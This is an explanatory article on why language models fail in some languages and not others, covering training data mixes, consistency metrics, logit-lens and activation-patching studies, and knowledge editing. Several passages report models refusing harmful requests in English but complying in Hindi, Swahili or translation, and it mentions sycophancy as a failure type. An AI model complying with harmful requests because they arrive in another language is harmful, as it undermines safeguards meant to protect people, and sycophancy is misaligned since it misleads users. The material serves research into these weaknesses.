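# What shared and language-specific errors reveal about where language model failures originate

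## What could make a model fail in every language, or in only one?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most current models can answer questions in dozens of languages, but a model's answers do not always agree across languages. A model may give the right date for a battle in English and a wrong one in Swahili, or decline a dangerous request in English and fulfil the same request in Hindi. On other questions, it makes the same mistake in every language. Researchers use these patterns as clues to where a failure comes from. The failure may be a factual error, an answer to a harmful request, a slanted answer on politics, or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim because the user made it).

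### Two prompts in three languages

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "What is the main religion in Thailand?" as an example of a question with only one correct answer (Buddhism). For a request for bomb-building instructions, the correct response is a refusal, meaning that the model declines to give them. If a model receives both prompts in English, Hindi and Swahili, it can succeed or fail in each language, so each prompt has eight possible combinations of results: success in all three languages, failure in all three, and six mixtures. The table below shows some of these combinations, with invented answers.

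| Pattern | Religion in Thailand (English / Hindi / Swahili) | Bomb instructions (English / Hindi / Swahili) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Buddhism / Buddhism / Buddhism | refuses / refuses / refuses |
| Same failure everywhere | Hinduism / Hinduism / Hinduism | complies / complies / complies |
| Failure in Swahili only | Buddhism / Buddhism / Islam | refuses / refuses / complies |
| Failure in English only | Hinduism / Buddhism / Buddhism | complies / refuses / refuses |
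| A different failure in each | Hinduism / Islam / Christianity | (no equivalent) |

A language-invariant failure is the same error on the same question in every language tested, as in the second row. A language-specific failure is an error that appears in only some of the languages on the same question. The last row contains three language-specific failures, because no wrong answer appears in more than one language. Cross-lingual consistency measures how often a model gives equivalent answers in different languages, whether right or wrong, so the first two rows are both perfectly consistent.

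Real models differ in which pattern they tend to show. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested several open models, which anyone can download, on 200 harmful requests in English and in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of requests in translation. Llama-3.3-70B's rates were 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation, while Qwen3.5-27B's were at or below 0.5% in both. Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, had similar rates of 8.5% and 10.1%, but its failures would be language-invariant only if the same requests got through in each language, which these rates don't show. For the three languages in the example, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, refused 89.5% of harmful requests in English, 66.3% in Hindi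 and 22.9% in Swahili.

### How one model handles many languages

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Frequent words in well-represented languages tend to get a single token, and other words are split into pieces. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), while the 2019 model GPT-2 needed 7.5 for the average Hindi word. With a more recent OpenAI vocabulary, *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted 1.22 tokens per word for English and a median of 2.29 for African languages.

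The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers, drawing on the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one as the next token of its answer, and repeats the process. A token's numbers at a given layer are called its activations. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which one property, such as harmfulness, varies.

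A model processes all languages through the same layers, so it can use one pattern of internal activity to represent Buddhism whether the prompt is in English or Hindi. Experiments have found many of these shared representations, though the sharing is incomplete.

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus with a very uneven mix of languages. Aziz and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A high-resource language has more than 1% of the pages and a low-resource language has less than 0.1%. English is high-resource, Swahili is low-resource, and Hindi falls between them.

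Developers then tilt the mix further towards English. Most of them do not publish the proportions, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated them by having models generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the languages. The paper puts Common Crawl at 43% English, and estimates that English made up 92% of the pretraining text for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3. Languages outside Common Crawl's ten largest, including Hindi and Swahili, made up about 1% of Qwen 3's estimated total. The method is rough. For Llama 2, whose developer published the proportions, the estimated and actual rankings of languages had a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

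Post-training, the later training that shapes the model into an assistant and teaches it when to refuse, also relies on English. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) describes the example conversations that developers use for this training as "overwhelmingly English-centric". A refusal in Swahili thus depends heavily on cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of knowledge or behaviour learned in another.

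### Where an error can enter

An error can begin with the text available in a language. If few Swahili pages mention religion in Thailand, the model has little to learn from in Swahili, and if many of those pages repeat a mistake, the model may learn it. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes an experiment that held non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added increasing amounts of English, up to a total of 225 billion. The added English did not necessarily make the models worse in the other languages, as long as enough text in those languages remained. This suggests that a gap in what a model knows in Swahili is due more to a shortage of Swahili text than to an excess of English.

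The model can also misread the prompt. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that reasoned in English about a maths problem written in another language. The problem said that a man sent two letters to each of several people, but the model read this as two letters in total and got the wrong answer. It got the right answer when it reasoned in the language of the question.

Errors in a test can look the same in a table of results as a model's language-specific failures. In a widely used set of maths problems, *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that human translators had turned "every second glass" into the German for "each additional glass", and that another translation had changed a Tuesday into a Thursday. A model that correctly solves the German problem as written is then marked wrong. Correct answers are also marked wrong when the grading program fails to find them in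 the response.

Errors can also originate in the stored fact or concept. Lu and colleagues tested the small model Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages using the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into words as though that layer were the last. When the model answered correctly, the English answer usually ranked first by around layer 21, and the answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the final layers. If languages share a stored fact in this way, an error in that fact should appear in all of them. But the model may also store a shared fact correctly and fail to retrieve it when asked in some languages, which would produce language-specific errors. In 78.3% of the wrong answers, the correct English answer never ranked first, although prompts in English brought it to the top more often.

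Models differ in how much they share across languages. In *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) found that smaller models did most of their intermediate processing in a space close to English, while larger models moved towards separate regions for each language.

With the bomb request, the model must also comply or refuse. Aziz and colleagues point out that it may give a harmful answer either because its activations don't indicate that the request is harmful or because they do but don't trigger a refusal. The user sees the same answer in both cases.

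The assistant's behaviour as a whole seems to be only partly shared across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal assistant manner from its manner when playing a character, in each of 31 languages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity to English was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent measurements in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise is unlikely to explain the low figure. The model could therefore answer a request in every language because post-training never covered it, or answer it only in Swahili because a refusal learned in English didn't carry over.

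A model can reach the correct answer internally and still output a wrong one. In the remaining 21.7% of the wrong answers in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the final output was a wrong word. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes the same kind of error, in which the correct fact is present in the middle layers but an incorrect answer replaces it during the switch to the target language (the language of the question). If the internal answer is already in English, an English prompt requires no such switch, so this error cannot occur. Lu and colleagues did not test Hindi or Swahili, so the proportions in those languages could be quite different.

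Finally, a model can fail in some languages and not others by chance. Models usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in each of three languages, independently. With one attempt per language, all three answers are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The other 48% of trials have mixed results, which would look like language-specific failures even though the model is equally good in all three languages. Many researchers avoid this by always taking the most probable token, as Aziz and colleagues did. But then an error that is only slightly more probable than the right answer looks the same as one the model would make every time under random sampling.

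### From the pattern to the source

| Where the error enters | Pattern to expect | When the pattern differs |
|---|---|---|
| Text available in a language | Language-specific, mostly in low-resource languages | Language-invariant if texts in every language repeat the same false claim |
| Reading of the prompt | Language-specific | Language-invariant if the question misleads in every language |
| Shared concept or stored fact | Language-invariant | Language-specific if prompts in some languages do not reach it |
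| Choice of behaviour | Language-specific if refusal transfers poorly from English | Language-invariant if post-training never covered the request |
| Wording of the answer | Language-specific, and absent in English if the internal answer is English | Hardly ever language-invariant |
| Random variation | Failures that move between languages when someone repeats the test | Language-specific in appearance after a single attempt |
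| The test itself | Language-specific, in the mistranslated version | Language-invariant if the answer key is wrong |

Any cause in the table can produce a failure in Swahili alone. If the model answers Islam in Swahili and Buddhism in the other two languages, the cause may be too little Swahili training text, a misread prompt, a stored fact that the Swahili prompt did not retrieve, a wrong word chosen at the last step, chance in sampling, or a bad translation. The model cannot simply lack the fact, because it answered correctly in the other two languages.

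If the model answers Hinduism in all three languages, there are fewer possible causes. Separate mistakes in reading or wording probably wouldn't produce the same wrong religion three times. The remaining possibilities are a false stored fact, the same false claim in text from all three languages, a faulty answer key, and coincidence. Fewer causes can be ruled out for the bomb request, because a model can fail it only by complying, and three unrelated causes would therefore produce the same result as one shared cause.

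A failure that appears in every language suggests a shared source, while a failure in only one language suggests a source specific to that language. These inferences are probabilistic. The same error in every language is evidence for a shared source only to the extent that a shared source makes that outcome more likely than separate sources would. Three kinds of evidence can overturn these inferences.

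Statistical controls account for errors that match across languages by chance. Lim and colleagues compute the share of wrong answers in one language that recur identically in another. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average was 44% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 15 languages. This figure overstates the evidence for common causes, because each question offers only a few wrong options and some of the overlap must be chance agreement. Hard questions also raise the failure rate in all languages at once without any shared fault inside the model. For language-specific failures, the useful controls are simply asking each question several times and checking the translation.

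Internal measurements can show that a failure seen in only some languages has a component shared across languages. Aziz and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and found that it separated harmful from harmless requests far better than chance in Swahili and five other low-resource languages, even where the models answered the harmful ones. Because a model may not use a signal it contains, they also added the direction to the activations, which brought refusals back in many of the low-resource cases. From the Swahili answers alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model had no usable sign of harm in that language.

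Controlled training comes closest to directly testing where a failure originates, because the researcher changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 training runs on mathematics and software tool calls, in which each language in a mixture had the same number of translated examples. Adding one language to English-only training improved results in that language in 87.5% of comparisons, and in non-English languages absent from the training mixture in 74.4%. In mathematics, the median gain was 8.4% for the added language and 1.6% for the others, which suggests that most of the weakness was specific to each language and a smaller part was shared.

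Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiment did not cover facts or refusals. Outsiders can seldom run a similar experiment on a large released model. Yoo and colleagues suspect that both pretraining text and post-training conversations contribute to the differences they measured between languages, but they could not test either explanation without access to the training data.

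## Can two languages give the same wrong answer without a common cause?

A model can give the same wrong answer in two languages even if nothing inside it connects the two mistakes. Before treating a language-invariant failure as a sign of a shared source, a researcher needs to know how many matching errors to expect without one.

### Accuracy, consistency and agreement on errors

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in one language. Cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions that it answers the same way in both languages, right or wrong. Agreement on errors is the share of matching answers among only the questions that it gets wrong in both languages. A model with 70% accuracy in both English and Hindi could fail on two sets of questions with no question in common. It would then give the same answer to only 40% of the questions, and there would be no joint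 errors to compare.

Researchers have used the word "consistency" for several quantities. A 2020 measure by Jiang and colleagues divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) also counts only correct answers in what it calls cross-lingual consistency, so matching wrong answers add nothing to either score.

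Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, argued that two wrong answers naming the same thing should also count as consistent. Their measure, RankC, compares how a model ranks a whole list of possible answers. For "Steve Jobs worked for", the list contains ten candidates, including Apple, Nintendo and Google. The model assigns a probability to each candidate in each language, which gives two rankings. For every position j, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC is a weighted average of these shares, which *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) writes for a question with M candidates as:

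RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σₖ e^(M−k)

The weights fall quickly, so the top of the ranking matters most. With four candidates, the weights are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The table below gives invented rankings for the question about Thailand's main religion.

| Rank | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hinduism | Hinduism | Buddhism |
| 2 | Buddhism | Islam | Hinduism |
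| 3 | Islam | Buddhism | Islam |
| 4 | Christianity | Christianity | Christianity |

For English and Hindi, P@j is 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 for j from 1 to 4, and RankC is 0.88. For English and Swahili, P@j is 0, 1, 1 and 1, and RankC is 0.36. English and Hindi score far higher even though both their answers are wrong, while one of the English and Swahili answers is right. Two correct answers would also score high, so accuracy figures are needed to tell whether a high RankC reflects shared knowledge or shared error.

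The score also depends on the number of candidates. Two random rankings have an average RankC of about 0.38 with four candidates and 0.16 with ten. Qi and colleagues used lists of about ten candidates in 17 languages, and the lowest average they found was 0.25, for the 2022 model BLOOM-3b, which is only slightly better than random. On one question, BLOOM-3b gave the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek. Qi and colleagues think this suggests that the first three languages share knowledge inside the model. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but matching answers alone cannot establish it.

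Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested several ways of making newer models more consistent. One method trains the model to prefer its English answer whenever its answer in another language differs. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, this training raised Gemma 3 4B's average consistency score (RankC) from 65.3% to 70.6% but lowered its accuracy from 49.1% to 45.3%. The method doesn't check whether the English answer is right, so it can spread English errors to other languages. Another method, which trains the model to rank answers the same way in different languages without favouring English, raised consistency in every combination of model and test, and usually raised accuracy too.

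Some questions should have different answers in different languages. The paper's example is whether to tip after a restaurant meal. The usual answer would be yes for someone asking in English and no for someone asking in Japanese, so a model that gave the same answer in both languages would get one of them wrong.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 30 wrong in English and 40 wrong in Hindi. If the errors are independent, the model should get 12 questions wrong in both languages (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If it also picks at random among the three wrong options for each question, it should give the same wrong answer in both languages on four of those 12, so agreement on errors is 33%.

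Real tests mix easy and hard questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with error rates of 10% in English and 20% in Hindi, and half are hard, with error rates of 50% and 60%. Suppose also that errors in the two languages are independent within each half. The overall error rates are 30% and 40%, so if errors were independent across the whole test, the model would get 12% of questions wrong in both languages. It actually gets 2% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones wrong in both, which averages to 16%. No shared mechanism produced this increase, which arises because the hard questions have higher error rates in both languages.

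In general, the expected rate of joint errors is the product of the two error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the chance of an error rises and falls on the same questions in both languages. Here the covariance is 0.04, the difference between 16% and 12%.

For comparison, suppose the model has stored ten false facts that it uses in both languages, and its other errors are independent. It then gives the same wrong answer in both languages to each of the ten questions about those facts, and makes 20 other errors in English and 30 in Hindi.

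| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Easy and hard halves | Ten shared false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in English | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong in Hindi | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong in both | 12 | 16 | 16.7 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 4 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Agreement on errors | 33% | 33% | 73% |

The number of joint errors is almost the same in the last two columns, so it is little help in identifying the cause, but agreement on errors differs clearly between them. The 44% that Lim and colleagues reported for Qwen 2.5 3B is a share of all the wrong answers in one language, including those to questions that the model got right in the other. In the first column of the table, that share would be 4 out of 30, or 13%. The chance level for this share depends on the model's accuracy in the other language, so comparing the 44% with 33% would be a mistake.

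Matching errors can wrongly suggest a common cause, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of the wrong answers and the others 20% each, two independent errors match 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so two errors always match.

### Matching errors that come from the test

A model that tends to guess the same letter can give the same wrong answer in two languages, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shared misconception. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and found that the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies. A statistical model fitted to those replies estimated that 90% of its guesses were "A". If Llama-3.2-1B guessed in both languages with this same tendency, and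 its other guesses were spread evenly over the remaining letters, two wrong guesses would match about 87% of the time when the correct answer was not "A".

To separate letter preference from missing knowledge, Ali asked each question four times, moving every option to a new letter each time. Missing knowledge should affect the same questions wherever the correct answer is placed, while the effect of a letter preference depends on the correct answer's letter. Apart from better models doing better overall, the strongest pattern in the models' shared failures followed the letter, though most of its strength came from Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test on any question.

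The study did not compare languages, but its method would also work across them. If the options appear in a different order in each language, a preference for "A" no longer selects the same answer. Letter preference can also affect RankC. In the knowledge test on which Gemma 3 became more consistent and less accurate, the model ranks the letters themselves, so having the same letter preference in every language would raise the score.

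The software that runs a test can also link errors. A model that samples its answers uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. When Ali used one seed for all the questions in a run, questions with the same correct letter tended to be right or wrong together. Using separate seeds removed the pattern. Running the same questions in English and Hindi with the same seed could therefore correlate errors that would otherwise be independent. Worked examples placed before the questions can also link errors. Llama-3-8B tended to copy their answer letters, so using the same examples in every language may produce the same wrong letter.

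If the answer key is wrong and a model answers correctly in both languages, the test records two identical errors. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model has 90% true accuracy in both languages and two of 100 keys are wrong. The two faulty keys would produce about 1.6 matching "errors" on average, while independent mistakes on the other 98 questions would produce about 0.3, so most of the apparent shared errors would come from the test.

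A translation mistake usually affects only one language, but a flaw in the original English question may appear in every translation. An ambiguous phrase in the original can also lead several translators to the same wrong reading. Checking a sample of the matching wrong answers against the source questions is probably the easiest way to find these cases.

Researchers often use another language model to judge answers to open-ended questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When the judge and the model share a wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. In a comparison of languages, this would hide some shared errors. If a model gives the same false answer in English and Hindi, and the judge would give that answer too, the test records two correct answers.

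### Different models also share wrong answers

A model could learn from English pages the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and learn it separately from Spanish pages. The matching answers would have a common cause outside the model, but not necessarily a shared representation inside it.

Separate models share no internal memory, so comparing them shows how often errors can match without common storage. Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models made the same errors on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, the figure was 42.3%. Random choices would have matched only 12.7%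 of the time, because most of those questions had ten options.

Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did models with the same architecture, as one would expect if common training data or methods lead to common mistakes. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

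The results do not show how much of the agreement comes from similar training and how much from the questions. If three quarters of all errors fall on one wrong option, independent wrong answers would match 59% of the time, which is almost the average on HELM. Faulty answer keys would also raise agreement, especially among accurate models. The random baseline of 33% is therefore too low for judging whether two models, or two languages, share a source of error.

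Agreement between different models on the same questions would be a better baseline for comparing languages. If one model's English and Hindi errors match 60% of the time, and its English errors match unrelated models' Hindi errors equally often, there is little reason to infer shared storage. If agreement within the model is much higher, the case for shared storage is stronger. Even then, the text this particular model was trained on may contain the same false claim in both languages.

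### The same answer with different reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reaches the same wrong answer by the same steps in two languages, a common cause might seem more likely. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the written reasoning of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in seven languages. The questions came from three tests, one on academic knowledge, one on science problems and one with yes/no questions that require common sense.

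The researchers divided the reasoning into steps and used a separate model to measure how similar the steps were in meaning. Because such models give consistently higher scores to some language pairs than to others, they rescaled the scores for each pair. On the new scale, 0 was the typical similarity of unrelated sentences and 1 was close to the highest similarity found between a sentence and its translation. They then matched each step with the most similar step in the other language. Even when both answers were correct, the average similarity was only 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the test.

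Some of this difference might come from rewording alone. To check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions in English and gave both versions to two of the six models. The two English solutions were more similar to each other than the original English solution was to those in other languages. The average difference was 0.090, and the English pair was more similar for 272 of 337 questions. Changing the language therefore changed the reasoning more than rewording the question did. The rescaling favoured the English pairs slightly, but by at most 0.024.

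A paraphrase control like this would also be useful for studying errors. If a model makes the same mistake in English and Hindi but gets a reworded English question right, the failure is not stable even within English, which a comparison between languages alone would not show. The study used one paraphrase per question and did not repeat identical prompts with random sampling, so it cannot separate sensitivity to wording from variation between samples.

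Sun and colleagues also looked at wrong answers in the English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs. The answers in the two languages matched in 11,401 cases, and in 225 of these (2.0%) the shared answer was wrong. In another 137 cases, both answers were wrong but different. Matching errors therefore made up 62% of joint errors, but 118 of the 225 came from the yes/no test, where two wrong answers have to match. Without the yes/no questions, the share would be 107 out of 244, or 44%, assuming that none of the 137 differing pairs came from that test.

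These figures don't measure how common shared errors are in general. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of the seven languages, because the main study compared correct solutions. Each of the 225 cases is therefore an error shared by two languages on a question that the model answered correctly in at least two others. The rule excludes questions that a model failed in all seven languages, which are the clearest candidates for a language-invariant failure.

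The reasoning behind these shared errors was less similar than the reasoning behind shared correct answers, with an effect size of 0.293. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair is more similar than a randomly chosen wrong pair, minus the probability of the reverse. But the shared errors all came from questions answered incorrectly in at least two languages, while 85% of the correct pairs came from questions answered correctly in all seven. When the researchers compared pairs from questions answered correctly in the same number of languages, the effect fell to 0.073 (95% confidence interval −0.061 to 0.209). Matching by test as well reduced it to 0.016.

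Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the contrast, as in the example with easy and hard halves. The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect, because the number of languages in which a model answers correctly is itself a measure of correctness. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. It could give different explanations for errors that come from the same stored false fact, or similar explanations for separate mistakes.

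### Changing a fact in one language

Researchers can test for common storage more directly by changing a fact inside the model, a technique called knowledge editing, because this intervenes on the suspected cause instead of only comparing answers. If English and French use the same stored fact about where Alan Turing was born, changing it through an English prompt should also change the French answer. If each language has its own copy, the French answer should stay the same.

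Two widely used editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of a layer as a memory. In this view, the subject of a question produces a pattern of numbers called a key, and the layer's weights convert the key into another pattern, called a value, which carries the answer. The methods first identify layers that seem to help recall facts, then calculate a change to the weights that makes one key produce a new value while disturbing other facts as little as possible. ROME changes one layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several.

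Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used these methods and ordinary fine-tuning to compare consistency with common storage. They built a set of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and tested several models with 7 billion parameters. For each language, they picked 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each correct answer with a plausible false one. They calculated two probabilities for every pair of languages:

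- Consistency was the probability that the model knew a fact in one language, given that it knew the fact in the other.
- Sharing was the probability that the false answer appeared in one language, given that the edit had worked in the other.

The two measures often gave different results. In most of the models, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic were highly consistent with one another, but edits rarely carried over between them. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which all use the Cyrillic alphabet, were more consistent with Latin-alphabet languages than with one another, but edits carried over better within the Cyrillic group. Between languages with different scripts, BLOOM-7B averaged 36% consistency and 8.4% sharing. Between languages with the same script, Mistral-7B averaged 54.7% consistency and 37.6% sharing.

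The models could also recall some facts only in certain languages. On average, they recalled 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13 languages. A model that stored every fact once and could use it in any language would not have such gaps.

The paper concludes that high consistency does not necessarily imply a shared representation. This fits with the suggestion in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) that similar internal representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient. An earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues (2023) seems to conflict with this. They inserted a small number of new facts in English, and the facts transferred only to languages with a high RankC with English. Script may explain both results, because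 the languages most consistent with English in that study also used the Latin alphabet.

Ifergan and colleagues measured consistency on correct answers, so their experiments don't directly address shared errors. Separate copies of a correct fact are easy to explain because people write the truth down in many languages, but separate copies of the same false fact require a widespread misconception, a tempting wrong answer or a coincidence. Correct answers can match without common storage, so wrong answers might too, but the experiments don't show how often this happens. A closer test would be to correct a language-invariant error in English and see whether it disappears in the other languages.

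The editing methods also have limits. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With AlphaEdit, a recent method, Llama's success rate on one set of facts was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 54.1% in Urdu and 57.9% in Chinese. On the same facts, another method, ROME, succeeded more often in German (72.6%) than in English (50.8%), and a third, MEMIT, succeeded in only 5.2% of cases in English.

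The researchers separated two problems to explain the failures. One is that an edit calculated from an English key may have little effect when a prompt in another language, such as Hindi, produces a different key. Let α be the fraction of the edit's change for the English prompt that also occurs for the prompt in the other language. In the layer edited with ROME, α was 0.212 for German but only 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu.

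The change may also point in the wrong direction. Let r₂ be the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would produce. The error of the transferred edit is r₂ − αr₁. Part of r₂ lies along r₁, with size γ relative to r₁, and the rest, r₂⊥, is at right angles to it. The relative squared error is then:

‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

A larger α can reduce the first term but has no effect on the second. The length of r₂⊥ was about 0.9 times that of r₁ in all four languages, so most of the error came from a direction that the English edit could not supply. When the researchers chose the best layer separately for each of 82 facts, the ratio was still between 0.77 and 0.80.

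They then trained Llama to make its activations for the same fact more similar across languages. Making an edit reach another language was not enough to make it work there. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but ROME's success rate barely changed, from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German.

Verma and colleagues note that these failures do not rule out shared representations, because a method may not edit the layer where the model stores the fact. The same objection applies to the low transfer between Chinese and Arabic in the 2024 experiments. The model might store a separate copy of a fact for each language, or it might use a shared copy that the edit did not change in the right way.

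Successful transfer is better evidence of a common component, but that component does not have to be a stored fact. Many names have the same spelling in English and Spanish, so a model may process them as the same tokens and produce similar keys. An edit could then carry over because the prompts look alike. Transfer between languages with different scripts is harder to explain this way, yet in BLOOM-7B, 28% of the successful edits in Italian also changed the answer in Hindi.

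## Does a model use the same internal concepts in every language?

Knowledge editing can show that an edit made in Italian also changes a model's answers in Hindi, but not which internal representations the two languages share. To find those, researchers examine the model's activations while it processes equivalent prompts in different languages. They decode the activations into words, copy them from one prompt to another, split them into simpler components, and trace how those components affect each other.

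### Reading the middle layers as words

The simplest method is the logit lens, which Lu and colleagues used to follow stored facts through the layers. It applies the model's final step to an earlier layer j:

P(next token at layer j) = softmax(U h⁽ʲ⁾)

Here h⁽ʲ⁾ stands for the activations at layer j, U is a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

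*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could follow the probability of both words from layer to layer. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it in the last few layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

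Llama 2 may have translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers represent meanings in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shows activations only as tokens from the vocabulary, so a language-neutral representation of a flower would appear as whichever word for flower was nearest. It also misses information that is not yet in a form close to the output, so the unreadable early layers may already contain the concept. Even when a researcher can read a word from the activations, later layers may not use it.

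### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves the activations at one token and layer, and inserts them at the matching point while the model processes a target prompt. If the output changes, the copied activations contained something that affects the answer.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In one example, the source prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the target prompt asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activations of the last token, one layer at a time:

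| Layer copied | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row, only the language changed. The output language therefore reaches the last token a few layers before the concept does, and the two can vary separately. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

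The result has two possible explanations. The model may represent the concept independently of any language, or it may represent "book" as a German word and then apply a step specific to German–Italian translation. To test this, the researchers averaged the activations for one concept over several language pairs and inserted the average into a prompt for a different pair. The model translated better with the average than without patching. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture. The findings held in six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

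Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in *When Meanings Meet* to find out when these shared concepts form. They tested 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, saved at different points in its training on 4 trillion tokens. In one test, the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French, and they inserted averaged activations for "mill" from other language pairs. The patch worked if the model wrote "moulin", the French word for mill. They used 256 pairs of nouns and checked the whole word the model wrote, because a correct first token can still lead to a wrong word ("organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token).

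Shared concepts appeared early in training. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, the model produced the intended word at least as often from the averaged activations as when it translated the word normally. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian, which had the smallest share of the training text of the three. Körner and colleagues suggest that a language can have access to the shared space and still be poorly connected to it.

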